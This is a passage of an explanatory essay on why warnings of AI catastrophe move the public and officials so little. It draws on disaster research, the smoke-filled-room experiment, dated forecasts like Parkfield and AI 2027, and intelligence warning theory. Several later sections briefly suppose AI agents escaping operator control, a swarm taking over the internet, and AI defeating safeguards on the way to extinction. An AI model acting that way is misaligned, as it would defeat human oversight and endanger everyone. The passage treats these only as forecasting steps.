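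The lack of a date is only part of the difficulty. Even if an AI warning gave the year, a family would still not know how to protect itself, whereas a family warned of a hurricane knows it can board up the windows and leave. Experiments that add dates to warnings can test how much the missing year matters on its own.

People's own experience with AI is mostly reassuring. In the Yahoo/YouGov survey, 85% of people who had used chatbots found them helpful. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports that 72% of US adults have used at least one major AI tool and 27% use AI every day. Someone warned of a flood can watch the river rise, but someone who has just read about extinction may next see AI when it helps to write an email. In detailed results from the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), 34% of heavy users expected AI to have a negative effect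 on the country over ten years, compared with 47% of light users. But people who already like AI probably use it more, so the gap does not show that using AI makes people less worried.

Someone who uses a chatbot may still accept the warning. If one worried person stops using chatbots, they lose a useful tool and the danger stays the same.

Lakshya Jain, who directs The Argument's polling, thinks the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see effects in their own lives. He compares it with abortion. Polls had shown that ending the constitutional right to abortion was unpopular, but they gave little idea of how badly it would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court did it in 2022. Lindell and Perry's model suggests something similar, because people have to see a threat as personal before they look for protection. But voters could reverse some of the ruling's effects, which they could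 not do after a fatal accident.

### Milling, trust and guidance

Milling is checking a warning against other sources before acting on it. Before a storm, people do this by turning on a second news channel, calling a relative or looking out of the window to see whether the neighbours are packing. Milling protects them from acting on mistakes and rumours, and for most hazards it ends when they get a clear sign of danger, such as a darkening sky or police at the door.

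A person who checks an AI extinction warning finds experts who disagree. According to SmarterArticles, after Coxon resigned, the Guardian sought the views of Stuart Russell, who has warned about AI for years, and Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute, who considers Terminator scenarios a large distraction from real problems. At about the same time, President Trump said he had no concerns about extinction. Without a deadline, a reader who finds this confusing can keep reading indefinitely instead of taking precautions.

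Low trust in AI companies is another obstacle to taking precautions. Much of the evidence about advanced AI comes from the companies that build it, but in the Quinnipiac University Poll, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in those companies' leaders. In the Politico poll, only about half of respondents thought that AI leaders who give warnings believe their own warnings.

Research on disaster preparation suggests that guidance does more than fear to get people to prepare. Michele Wood, Dennis Mileti and colleagues (2012) analysed a survey of about 3,300 US households on preparing for terrorism and other hazards. Households had prepared more if they had received more information about what to do and had seen other people doing it. The information seemed to work partly by convincing people that the steps were effective, and partly by getting them to talk to each other. So milling can spread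 a precaution as well as delay it, if people have a specific precaution to discuss.

Lindell and his colleagues also found, in studies of households in earthquake areas, that people's belief that a precaution would protect their family or property was a better predictor of whether they took it than its cost or the effort involved. These are correlations, and people who have already taken a precaution have a reason to say it works. Experiments, mostly in health, give some support. Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues (2015) combined 248 samples totalling more than 27,000 people and found that frightening messages changed attitudes and behaviour on average. The messages worked better when they also told people that the recommended action was effective or that they could carry it out.

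The 2023 extinction statement calls for a global priority, which governments can set, but it includes no action that an individual reader could take. Some insiders have apparently come up with their own precautions. Coxon told the BBC that colleagues were making contingency plans and that some had looked at property in the countryside. A remote house might help if a cyberattack cut off food and power to cities, but it would not protect against extinction.

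### Britain's second bank account

The British public got some personal advice about AI in December 2026, when Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told BBC radio that he had two bank accounts and that other people might consider the same "to add a bit of resilience". LBC's *AI minister suggests precaution people can take amid threat of cyber attacks* reports that he also recommended updating software promptly and using two-factor authentication. Downing Street called the bank account suggestion a personal view.

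The advice does well on several of Lindell and Perry's questions. It names a cheap step that most people can take in an afternoon, and people can easily see how it could help. If an attack shuts down one bank, the customer can still buy food with money held at another. Nikhil Rathi, the head of the UK's financial regulator, also asked people to consider whether they had more than one account. Millions of people had just seen what an outage looks like, after the attack on the Department for Work and Pensions.

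The minister's advice to open a second bank account was incomplete. ITPro's *Open second bank account to protect against cyber attacks, AI minister says* points out that the accounts have to be with different banking groups to help, since banks with different names can belong to the same group. It cites research by Kroo Bank in which 47% of UK adults already had more than one account. Critics replied that many people struggle to keep a reasonable balance in one account. Neena Sharma of the security company Filigran found it funny that, after trillions invested in AI, citizens should fall back on spare accounts or cash.

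Downing Street's response probably weakened the advice further. People who check a warning want to know whether the authorities agree, and the prime minister's office distanced itself from its own minister two or three days after Burnham had called AI a danger to national security. There are no figures on how many people opened an account, so nobody can say whether the advice worked.

The bank account also addressed a different hazard from the one that worried the minister most. LBC reports that Narayan had suggested the day before that he was concerned about AI leading to human extinction, but all his personal advice was about ordinary cyberattacks, where he had something useful to recommend. Such advice hardly needs a date, because a second account costs little to keep and helps whenever the outage comes. A date matters more for precautions that are expensive or wear out, such as a month's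 supply of food and water, which people won't keep fresh for thirty years if they are told only that they will need it "eventually".

### The smoke-filled room

People may also hold back because nobody else looks alarmed. The psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley tested this in 1968 with male students at Columbia University. Each student came for an interview about city life and filled in a questionnaire in a waiting room while the experimenters pumped smoke through a wall vent. The experimenters waited up to six minutes for someone to report the smoke, which by then was thick enough to obscure vision.

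| Who was in the room | Result |
|---|---|
| One student alone | 18 of 24 students reported the smoke (75%) |
| One student with two actors who ignored the smoke | 1 of 10 students reported it (10%) |
| Three students who knew nothing of the experiment | Somebody reported it in 3 of 8 groups (38%) |

If each student in a group of three had been as likely to report the smoke as a student alone (75%), at least one would have reported it in 98% of groups (1 − 0.25<sup>3</sup>). Latané and Darley concluded that each student looked at the others, saw calm faces and decided that there was no emergency, while the others did the same. Students who did not report the smoke later explained it as steam, smog or a "truth gas". Nearly all of them said they had paid little attention to anyone else in the room.

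Eliezer Yudkowsky built his essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) on this experiment. He argued that a fire alarm lets people leave without looking foolish, because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it. Smoke under the door is often better evidence of a fire, but it doesn't create this common knowledge. He predicted that there would never be a time before the end when it was common knowledge that powerful AI was close and people could act together without fear of embarrassment.

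One reason Yudkowsky gave for the public not to expect a clear signal from experts was that even the people doing the work may not see success coming. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and the brothers flew in 1903. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he ran the first reactor.

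Katja Grace, a researcher who studies the future of AI, objected in 2021 that an alarm is only one of many ways groups get over their reluctance to look frightened. The experiment may also be a poor guide to how people behave in mortal danger. Peter Fischer and colleagues (2011) combined decades of research and found that the presence of other people held bystanders back less in dangerous emergencies.

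The events of 2026 count against Yudkowsky's argument about embarrassment. Over 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a public statement on slowing AI development, and their chief executives backed it or called for a slowdown themselves. In September, according to SmarterArticles, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence, with penalties modelled on those for illegal nuclear weapons work. A British minister could say that he worried about extinction and then give banking tips the next morning. In 2017, voicing that worry might have harmed a political career.

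Yudkowsky was more accurate about common knowledge. Trump called the danger a hoax, Yann LeCun blamed the break-ins on engineering errors, and experts still disagreed about whether self-improving AI was a year away or much further. No event in 2026 settled these disagreements for everyone at once, as an alarm would. Yudkowsky could therefore count everything that happened that year as smoke rather than an alarm. But if only worldwide agreement qualifies as an alarm, his prediction becomes very hard to test before it is too late.

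The larger weakness of the comparison is that a citizen who is no longer embarrassed to fear AI has no obvious way to act on the fear, whereas a student at Columbia who got over his embarrassment could walk into the corridor and tell somebody. SmarterArticles claims that "nothing happened" after the September warnings, and its most specific evidence is a London protest that drew about 300 people. That march took place in February, more than six months before the warnings, so it cannot show how people reacted to them. It shows only that few people will join a protest about AI even when organisers give them a time and a place.

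### Whether worry is limited

Some researchers think that people have a *finite pool of worry*, so more concern about one danger leaves less for others. The psychologist Elke Weber gave the example of Argentine farmers who became less worried about the climate as they grew more worried about politics. If she is right, people may worry little about extinction because they are already worried about rent and medical bills.

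Critics of extinction warnings have used the same idea against them. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* asked people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday", for fear that stories about extinction would draw attention from today's risks, including biased algorithms, false information and lost jobs.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested this claim in three experiments, published in 2025, with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. They randomly assigned people to read news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe raised concern about catastrophe without reducing concern about immediate harms. People in every group worried more about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

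Reading a few headlines is a mild treatment, and Hoes and Gilardi measured opinions straight afterwards. Months of coverage might have a different effect, and space on a newspaper's front page and time in a parliament are limited. They also did not test whether worry about the cost of living displaces worry about AI, which is the more relevant question here.

Attention may be scarcer than worry. Darrick Evensen and colleagues (2021) surveyed the same British people before and during the Covid-19 pandemic and found that their concern about climate change had held up. Matthew Sisco and colleagues (2023) found signs that the pandemic drew attention away from climate change, for instance in Twitter posts, but no sign that it reduced people's worry. AI polls show a similar pattern. A large majority express concern when pollsters ask about AI, but voters surveyed by Pew put ten other issues above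 it.

### Leaving it to the government

People who accept the warning may take few precautions because there is little they can do, in which case their behavior needs no psychological explanation. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that he expected self-driving trucks to threaten his job and did not know where AI would end up. He added, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." On this view he is right, because a few companies and governments decide how AI develops. A sensible person who fears it will ask them to be careful and otherwise carry on as usual.

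The polls support this quite well. About eight in ten people in the AP-NORC survey said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Quinnipiac found that 86% would require companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. People who are more afraid of AI are also more likely to want the government to do more. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's survey, 83% of those who expected AI to have a very negative impact said the government had done too little, against 43% of those who expected a very positive one. Most people also do not want to give up AI's benefits. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that very few Americans wanted to stop AI completely, partly because they hoped for medical discoveries and thought the country had to keep up with China.

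It is harder to explain why people who accept the warning do not press the demand at elections. One answer is that voting is a poor way to do so. About four in ten Americans trust neither main party on AI, according to the Los Angeles Times, and voters who see no difference between the parties on an issue have no reason to vote on it, however much it matters to them. The Pew Research Center and AP-NORC figures measure AI's importance to people's vote, so they probably understate how seriously people take the danger.

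Whether a precaution seems worthwhile also depends on whose survival a person has in mind. Suppose a few evenings of campaigning have a one-in-a-million chance of getting a law passed that would cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point. The campaigner's own chance of survival improves by one in 100 million, which hardly justifies the time. Across 8 billion people, the same effort saves 80 lives on average. With these invented numbers, staying at home makes sense for people who think only of themselves, but much less sense for people who care about everyone else and believe the warning they endorsed in a poll.

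Americans are more willing to oppose AI when it takes the form of a local data centre. Quinnipiac found that 72% opposed an AI data centre in their own community, and in Pew's survey 61% of voters disliked political leaders who support one nearby, while 8% liked them. Gallup, as EconoTimes reports, found that 30% of voters rated data centre construction extremely important to their vote for Congress. A proposed data centre has an address, a planning decision and officials whom residents can vote out, so opponents know where and roughly when to act. They also have other motives, including electricity prices and the local environment, and if one town rejects a data centre, the developer may just build it in the next.

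## Does adding a date make a warning more effective?

Adding a date to an AI warning probably does little on its own. In an experiment on AI and jobs, Americans who read that AI would arrive in 2026 were no more alarmed than those who read that it would arrive in 2060. Dates are more useful for hazards such as storms, where people know what to do and mainly need to know when to do it. A date can also backfire. People may relax until it is close, and critics remember if the predicted year passes without the event.

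### Menon and Zhang's experiment on AI and jobs

In March 2024 the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang surveyed 2,440 US adults to find out whether a nearer date makes people more worried about AI. They randomly assigned the participants to four groups. Three groups read that experts expected advances in machine learning and robotics to threaten a wide range of jobs, including those of software engineers, legal clerks, teachers and nurses. Each of these groups was given a different year for the arrival of this "transformative AI" (2026, 2030 or 2060). The fourth group was a control.

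Everyone then estimated when AI would take over their own job and other people's jobs, and said how confident they were. They also rated their worry about losing work and their support for several policies, including a universal basic income, limits on automation and money for retraining.

According to the abstract of UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), shorter timelines generally did not increase concern about job loss or support for these policies. When Menon and Zhang pooled the three groups that had read a year, they found more concern about technological unemployment than in the control group, but no difference in views on policy.

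UC Merced's news article *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) is inconsistent about how the study affected worry. It reports that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious, but later that only the 2060 text raised worry significantly. The study's abstract counts against the claim about shorter timelines. All three texts may have raised worry a little, with only the 2060 group's increase reaching statistical significance. That would not show that a distant year works better than a near one, because two groups can have almost the same average while one passes a significance test and the other just misses it.

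The article says that the control group received "no timeline information", but it is unclear what these people read. If they read the same warning without a year, the experiment shows what adding a date does. If they read nothing about AI, it shows only how a dated warning compares with no warning, and the warning alone could explain the pooled rise in concern. In either case, the comparison between 2026, 2030 and 2060 is useful for testing whether a near date works better than a distant one, but it doesn't test whether any date works better than none.

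Menon and Zhang could also have missed a very small effect of the nearer years, though a large one is unlikely. With about 610 people in each group, a survey like this has roughly an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.16 standard deviations (a measure of how widely answers spread around the average). Researchers usually call 0.2 a small effect.

People may not have believed the nearer dates. The texts hardly changed their estimates of when jobs would disappear, so the experiment is weak evidence of how people would behave if they expected AI within two years. Menon and Zhang suggest that 2060 may have seemed more credible than a claim of imminent disruption.

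Other surveys from about that time fit this explanation. The Boston Fed's *Shaping the Future of Work* found most US workers were not immediately worried about losing their jobs to AI, although about 21% expected it to worsen their finances within one to five years. *When Will AI Transform Society?* (Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza, 2025) reports a 2024 survey that asked 1,026 people in Sweden what AI would lead to and when. Only 28% thought machines would ever do all jobs as well as people, and those who did tended to put this more than 20 years away. About 34% expected superintelligent machines beyond human control. Even many of the Swedes who expected machines to match people at every job would have found a warning dated 2026 far too early, whereas 2060 fitted their estimates.

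A near date might be more credible now, after the break-ins of summer 2026. People who aren't worried about losing a job in 2030 might also take the prospect of extinction that year more seriously. But the claim that a date would rouse the public needs better evidence than this experiment provides.

### A warning without a year that changed opinions

An undated text can move people a little. In late 2024, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy for *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (2026). Some of them read a statement in which a fictitious politician predicted that AI and automation would worsen working conditions and reduce jobs, and promised policies to protect workers. The statement gave no year, as the paper describes it. It raised the share who wanted politicians to intervene by 6.7 percentage points, from 64%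 in a control group that read no statement.

This experiment and Menon and Zhang's differ in other ways besides the missing year. The politician proposed a remedy as well as warning of the danger, and participants were asked whether politicians should do anything at all. The pattern was less clear when Battiston and colleagues asked about particular policies. Support for redistribution and education rose by similar amounts whether people had read a pessimistic, an optimistic or a balanced statement.

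About 43% of the whole sample said they would sign a petition on the subject, but only around 3% did. Both experiments suggest that a short text about AI can persuade people that there is a problem without winning their support for a particular solution, whether or not the text includes a year.

### Construal level theory

Menon and Zhang took their idea from *construal level theory*, developed by the psychologists Nira Liberman and Yaacov Trope. According to the theory, people think more abstractly about things that are *psychologically distant*: far away in time or space, unlikely, or remote from themselves. A guest might think of a wedding next year as a couple celebrating their love, but the night before, think about what to wear and how to get there.

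An undated AI warning is distant in most of these ways, so adding a near year should make the danger more concrete. Many researchers also assume that people are more ready to act when a danger is more concrete. The hope that dates will shorten the warning lag depends on both being true.

Psychologists often measure abstract thinking with a questionnaire that offers two descriptions of each everyday action. "Locking a door", for example, can be "securing the house", which gives the purpose, or "putting a key in the lock", which gives the method. The purpose is the more abstract description. In a 1998 experiment, Liberman and Trope found that people thinking about the distant future chose more of the abstract descriptions. The difference was 0.92 standard deviations, which is very large, but the experiment had only 32 participants.

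Researchers at 78 laboratories repeated the original experiment with 2,941 people, and the effect almost disappeared. *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues, 2025) reports a difference of 0.08 standard deviations. On average, people chose 9.41 of 19 abstract descriptions for the distant future and 9.09 for the near future. Participants had clearly noticed the difference in time, so careless reading is unlikely to explain the result. The laboratories also tested distance in space, likelihood and closeness to other people, and found no convincing support for the theory in any of these tests.

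Other evidence is mixed but mostly unfavourable. In an experiment with 485 students, *Does temporal distance influence abstraction?* (Sánchez, Coleman and Ledgerwood) found a difference of 0.28 standard deviations between imagining life in one day and in one year. SIPS's *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025), a conference presentation, reports that 19 of 20 published studies failed to replicate with much larger samples. A commentary, *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal*, defends the theory by citing recent large studies that support it, and raises the question of why the 78 laboratories got a different result.

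Calderon and colleagues tested only whether distance makes thinking more abstract, not whether it changes behaviour. A near date could still worry people for a simpler reason, such as having less time to prepare. But the theory now gives little reason to expect that naming a year will make an AI catastrophe feel much more real.

### Climate change and the feeling of closeness

Campaigners often say that people fail to act on climate change because it seems far away. In 2023 the psychologists Anne van Valkengoed, Linda Steg and Goda Perlaviciute argued that campaigners overestimate how distant it seems to people. In surveys, most people already see climate change as happening now and affecting places near them. In studies, trying to make it feel closer had inconsistent effects on people's willingness to act. If people do little about a danger they think has already arrived, the lack of a date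 cannot be the main reason.

Researchers can make a danger feel personal without giving a date. Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (*The As-If Machine*, 2026) built a system in which a person and an AI program write a story together about that person's life after some event. They tested it on two topics, each with a comparison group that read a story written by experts. The table gives the advantage of writing the personal story, in standard deviations.

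| Subject of the story | How close the risk felt | Support for policies against it |
|---|---|---|
| A long wait for a medical specialist after cuts to science funding (1,007 people) | +0.36 | +0.16 |
| Daily life after a cyberattack on satellites (894 people) | +0.38 | +0.54 |

The two stories made the risks feel closer by almost the same amount, but only the satellite story greatly changed people's views on policy. Compared with writing about something unrelated, the science funding story had a small effect on policy views that could have been due to chance. Ashkinaze and colleagues had improved their policy questions between the two experiments, which may explain some of the gap. The science funding story also had its largest effects on people who knew little about the subject, and almost none on the policy views of those who knew more.

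Someone warning about AI might try the same method with a cyberattack on a bank or a hospital. Extinction is harder to present as a personal story because there would be no survivors whose daily lives it could describe.

The Zurich experiments with AI headlines found that people worry more about AI's present harms than about a future catastrophe (Neuroscience News, *People Worry More About Today's AI Harms Than Future Catastrophes*). This does not show that people would worry more about the same catastrophe if it were predicted for 2030 instead of 2060, because present harms such as lost jobs and disinformation differ from extinction in kind, and people are more certain that they are real.

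### How people read a time window

A forecast that gives a window of time avoids the false precision of a single year, but people often misread it. Emma Doyle, John McClure and colleagues in New Zealand gave people forecasts of a volcanic eruption within a stated period and asked how likely it was at different points in that period. With a ten-year window, people thought an eruption was less likely today than in the tenth year. In a 2014 study, the researchers found the same tendency with windows of less than a week, among scientists as well as non-scientists. McClure, Doyle and a colleague later found a similar pattern in judgements about earthquakes and aftershocks.

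Hearing "within ten years" as "in about ten years" can be a dangerous mistake. Suppose a volcano has a 10% chance of erupting within ten years, and the *hazard rate* (the chance that it erupts in the next short period if it has not erupted yet) is constant. The chance of an eruption in the first year is about 1.05%. The chance that it comes in the tenth year is about 0.95%, slightly lower because the volcano may already have erupted. Someone who makes this mistake will put off preparing, even though the danger is already as high as it will be later in the decade.

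With AI, people who expect the harm late in the period may be partly right. If AI systems become more capable every year and safeguards do not keep up, the hazard rate rises, and more of the risk falls near the end. Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within a decade does not show how the risk is divided among the years. A forecaster who thinks the danger is already substantial should say so separately, for example by adding a probability for the next twelve months.

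### Deadlines and lead times

Even a clear deadline for acting can reduce the number of people who act. Stephen Knowles, Maroš Servátka and colleagues tested this in New Zealand by inviting people to complete an online survey that earned a donation to charity for each response. They gave some people a week, some a month and some no deadline. The fewest people responded with a one-month deadline, and the most responded with no deadline.

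Knowles and colleagues suggest that a one-month deadline made the task seem less urgent, so people put it off and then forgot. A request with no deadline may have implied that the answer was wanted soon. The result may not carry over to governments, because a survey takes a few minutes to fill in and a law or an international agreement takes years. It is still evidence against the assumption that people always wait when they have no deadline. It also suggests that a warning with a date of 2040 could be less effective than one with no date, if readers think they can wait until 2039 to start.

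In 2008, the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter studied whether extra time helps when people know what to do, by comparing warnings and casualties for tornadoes in the United States between 1986 and 2002. Warnings reduced injuries, by more than 40% at some lead times. Deaths fell as the lead time rose to about 15 minutes, but at longer lead times there were more deaths than with no warning.

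The rise in deaths depended on only five tornadoes, so it may have been a coincidence. The gain up to 15 minutes is easier to explain, because a family needs a few minutes to reach a basement and has little use for another hour. Nobody knows how many years governments would need to make AI safe, or exactly what they should do in that time. A date would help governments much more once they had a plan and knew how long it would take.

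### How much trust a false alarm costs

A *false alarm* is a warning followed by no harm, whether or not the warning was reasonable at the time. A dated warning is easier to count as a false alarm than an undated one. How much this should worry people who give warnings depends on whether others stop listening after false alarms.

Simmons and Sutter found some evidence that false alarms make later warnings less effective. In a 2009 study, they compared parts of the United States with different shares of false tornado warnings. Where this share was one standard deviation higher, tornadoes killed 12% to 29% more people than otherwise expected and injured 14% to 32% more. People in these places may have learned to ignore warnings, although the study did not observe how people responded to them.

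Surveys of residents, however, suggest that false alarms have little effect on how people respond. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter interviewed people in South Carolina after two hurricanes in 1996 threatened the state but made landfall elsewhere. The false alarms had little influence on whether people would evacuate next time. JungKyu Rhys Lim, Brooke Fisher Liu and Michael Egnoto surveyed 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States and found that residents did not know how often local tornado warnings were false. A county's actual false alarm rate did not predict whether people there said they took shelter.

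A laboratory experiment by Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn, published in 2015, helps explain the disagreement. Participants decided each night whether to pay to salt the roads, using advice based on a forecast of freezing weather. People who received many false alarms trusted the advice less and followed it less often, but moderate changes in the false alarm rate had little effect. Giving people the probability of freezing improved their decisions more than reducing false alarms did.

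Giving a probability helps because it prepares people for the event not happening. Someone who heard "a 30% chance of frost" has no reason to feel misled if there is no frost. Similarly, someone who warns of a 10% chance of an AI disaster within ten years loses less credibility if it doesn't happen than someone who names a year, provided that people remember the 10%.

Weather warnings are an imperfect guide to AI warnings. People in a tornado region receive several warnings a year, can see whether a storm came, and have usually known someone harmed by one. No one has lived through an AI catastrophe, so the public has less reason to forgive a mistaken date. But almost nobody has paid for AI precautions that proved unnecessary, so false alarms have done most people little harm beyond some worry.

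### The Parkfield earthquake prediction

American scientists tried a dated warning at Parkfield, a tiny settlement on California's San Andreas fault. Earthquakes of about magnitude 6 had struck there in 1857, 1881, 1901, 1922, 1934 and 1966, on average 21.8 years apart, which would put the next one near the start of 1988. In 1985 William Bakun and Allan Lindh of the US Geological Survey predicted it for about that time, give or take roughly five years. The Survey gave it about a 95% chance of coming before 1993.

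The earthquake came on 28 September 2004, more than eleven years after the window closed. Its size and location were about as predicted. The scientists should have been less confident about the time, because the intervals between earlier earthquakes were 24, 20, 21, 12 and 32 years, and two of the five were more than five years from the average. Bakun and Lindh treated the 1934 earthquake as early, which made the series look much more regular than it was.

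In 1988 California used the dated prediction as a reason to send more than 100,000 households in the region a brochure on the danger and how to prepare for it. Dennis Mileti and Colleen Fitzpatrick surveyed three nearby communities and found that the information led people to look for more and talk it over, and that some of them then prepared. Because the brochure also told people what to do, the survey cannot separate the effect of the date from the effect of the advice.

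A second false alarm followed in October 1992. After a small earthquake at Parkfield, officials warned that there was at least a 37% chance of the larger one within three days. It did not happen, but a 37% forecast should fail more often than not, so this failure is much easier to excuse than that of the 95% forecast.

The scientists had also placed instruments along the fault to record the predicted earthquake. When it finally came, they recorded it in great detail and found no clear warning sign in the data from before it. The prediction led to useful research even though its date was wrong. Seismologists now generally publish window forecasts, such as the probability of a large earthquake in the San Francisco Bay area over 30 years.

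Parkfield is an unusually favourable case for a dated warning, since the scientists could draw on six earlier earthquakes at the same place. Forecasters of an AI catastrophe have no earlier cases and must rely on trends in what AI systems can do.

### AI 2027 and its changing dates

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, drew far more attention than most forecasts, and US Vice President JD Vance said the following month that he had read it. The year in the title probably helped the warning get noticed, but so did the format. Kokotajlo and colleagues told a detailed, month-by-month story about a fictional company, and a forecast with the same date in a table might have gone unnoticed.

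The title also misled people about what the writers believed. They had chosen 2027 as roughly the most likely single year for the main events. By publication, Kokotajlo's *median*, the year by which he thought the chance reached 50%, was 2028, and some of his co-authors had later medians. The most likely year can be earlier than the median. If the chances are 20% for 2027, 15% for each of the next two years and less for each year after that, 2027 is the most likely year, but the total does not reach 50% until 2029.

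In June 2025 a physicist who writes under the name titotal published a long critique of the model behind the dates. One version of the model assumed that the length of the tasks AI could complete would keep doubling, and that each doubling would take 10% less time than the last. If the first doubling takes *T* months, the time for all the doublings together, even if there are infinitely many, is

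*T* + 0.9*T* + 0.81*T* + … = 10*T*

If the first doubling takes five months, task length becomes infinite after 50 months. The assumed shape of the curve therefore leads to an early date almost regardless of how capable AI is at the start. The forecasters acknowledged some of the problems and revised the model, but continued to defend the idea that progress might accelerate.

At the end of 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues published a new model that put full automation of programming about three years later than their old one did. By then, Kokotajlo's own median estimate for when AI could do all the programming at a leading AI company was late 2029. In April 2026, after three months of quick progress, he brought it forward to mid-2028, close to his estimate when the AI 2027 scenario came out.

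The later date got plenty of attention. In January 2026 *The Guardian* reported that a leading expert had delayed the timeline for AI's possible destruction of humanity, though the revised forecast was about programming. In 2025 Sriram Krishnan, an AI adviser at the White House, had already called the idea of imminent human-level AI a harmful distraction that had been proved wrong, even though the end of 2027 was still more than two years away.

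Critics fairly complained that the title implied more certainty than the forecast contained. But forecasters who never revised their estimates as evidence arrived would deserve less trust. Kokotajlo and colleagues also checked their scenario against events and found that by the end of 2025, progress on what they could measure had run at about 65% of the pace they had described. Nobody can run such a check on an undated warning. There is no good measure of how much the revisions reduced trust, but they had evidently not ended public worry by September 2026.

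### The objection to turning a possibility into a deadline

The argument about dates returned in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon said that people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". On 22 September, Deccan Chronicle's *Facts Over Fear* (2026), an AFP report, said that a United Nations panel on AI had warned against "apocalyptic" rhetoric. It also mentions an engineer who had left Google DeepMind in July and thought it might already be "too late to avoid" humanity's eradication. Saying that it may be too late is even less helpful than giving no date, because it gives people no reason to take precautions.

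Two days later the physicist Edwar Davila Montenegro set out the objection in more detail in *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction* (2026). Davila Montenegro accepts that Coxon said "could" but objects when others repeat the warning as a date. Predicting dangerous abilities by 2030 is a much weaker claim than predicting extinction by 2030. For extinction, companies or attackers would also have to use those abilities, and the AI would have to defeat the safeguards and then kill everyone, all by the same deadline, and each of these steps needs its own argument.

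Davila Montenegro also explains why multiplying guesses about each step can mislead. If three steps each have a 50% chance and are independent, the chance of all three is 12.5%. But an AI system capable enough to defeat one safeguard may well defeat the next. In the extreme case, the steps always happen together and the chance of all three is 50%, so two people who agree on the probability of each step can still disagree widely about the result.

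A warning can still give a time. A forecaster can state a probability for a period, show the assumptions behind it and say what would change it, as Davila Montenegro asks of a credible forecast. Hubinger's estimate meets part of this standard by giving a probability and a period. It implies a chance of 90%, or a little less, that humanity survives the decade. The phrase "could kill us all by the end of the decade" fits a 1% chance as well as a 90% chance, so a minister cannot tell from it how much to spend.

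Forecasts that give a probability of extinction within a set period convey uncertainty but are very hard to test. Nobody would be left to compare them after an extinction, and a safe period does little to show which forecast was better. Suppose an official gives equal credence to two forecasters, one who puts the risk over ten years at 10% and another who puts it at 1%. If the decade passes safely, the official's confidence in the first forecaster should fall only from 50% to about 48%.

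People can test a forecaster sooner on the steps that come before the catastrophe. Dario Amodei's worry about a swarm of AI agents concerns one such step, although he gave no probability. If a forecaster gave separate probabilities that, by September 2027, a swarm will be able to take over the internet, an agent will escape its operator's control, and serious damage will occur, people could judge all three within a year. Separate probabilities would also show which part of the argument a sceptic doubts. Yann LeCun and Hubinger might agree about what AI agents will be able to do next year but disagree entirely about whether anyone will lose control of them.

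## Why do officials wait for a more specific warning?

Officials often wait because they can't tell from a general warning what to protect, when to start or how much to spend. Research on surprise attacks suggests that governments act in time mainly when they have precise information and leaders willing to believe it. Elections give officials another reason to wait, because American voters have rewarded presidents for helping disaster victims but not for preventing the damage. Waiting is riskier with AI, since a precise warning may never come.

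### Strategic and tactical warning

In intelligence work, a *strategic warning* tells officials that a threat exists or is growing. A *tactical warning* tells them who will attack, where, when and how. *Strategic Warning* (Davis, 2003), a paper for the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), compares a government with only a strategic warning to a homeowner worried about burglars. The homeowner doesn't know when a burglar will come but can still fit lights, better locks and an alarm, which work on any night. The homeowner has to pay for them without knowing whether a burglar will ever come, and may be ridiculed for it.

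An undated AI warning is a strategic warning. The British tests of Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026 came closer to a tactical warning, because they identified a specific ability and showed businesses what to defend.

Davis argues that governments cannot rely on tactical warnings, since even the best intelligence services miss some attacks. He adds that without an earlier strategic warning, a government won't pay for the people and equipment that might detect a particular plot. He cites scholars who think a prepared government with no specific warning limits the damage better than an unprepared government that receives one.

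Officials who wait assume that better evidence will arrive in time. In her article *Strategic Warning*, the intelligence analyst Cynthia Grabo describes a widely held belief that evidence improves as an attack approaches. The AI Security Institute warned that signs of recursive self-improvement may appear only after it has begun, which is a particular reason to doubt this belief in the case of AI.

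### Betts and Dahl on failures to act

In 1978 the political scientist Richard Betts argued that intelligence failures are inevitable. He blamed the major ones mainly on leaders' psychology, because leaders often hear a correct estimate and dismiss it. He also doubted the usual remedies. Leaders who appoint a devil's advocate may stop listening to someone whose job is to disagree. Planning for the worst case every time is expensive and produces so many false alarms that people stop reacting.

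If Betts is right, a more accurate AI forecast alone would not make a reluctant leader act. But his argument is hard to test, because after any disaster someone can find a leader who misjudged the evidence.

Erik Dahl compared intelligence failures with successes in *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* (2013). According to START, a terrorism research consortium at the University of Maryland, he found that prevention depends on both precise tactical intelligence and decision-makers willing to act on it. He also found that the strategic intelligence leaders often ask for is too general to create urgency, according to the book's synopsis on the bookselling site AbeBooks.

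Two of his cases are the Japanese attacks on Pearl Harbor and Midway. On 27 November 1941, the US Navy warned its commanders to expect an aggressive Japanese move within days, and suggested the Philippines, Thailand or Borneo as targets. The commanders in Hawaii knew roughly when to expect an attack, but the warning pointed them to the wrong places, and Japan bombed Pearl Harbor ten days later. By the following June, codebreakers had worked out that Japan would attack Midway and roughly when. Admiral Chester Nimitz believed them and had his aircraft carriers waiting.

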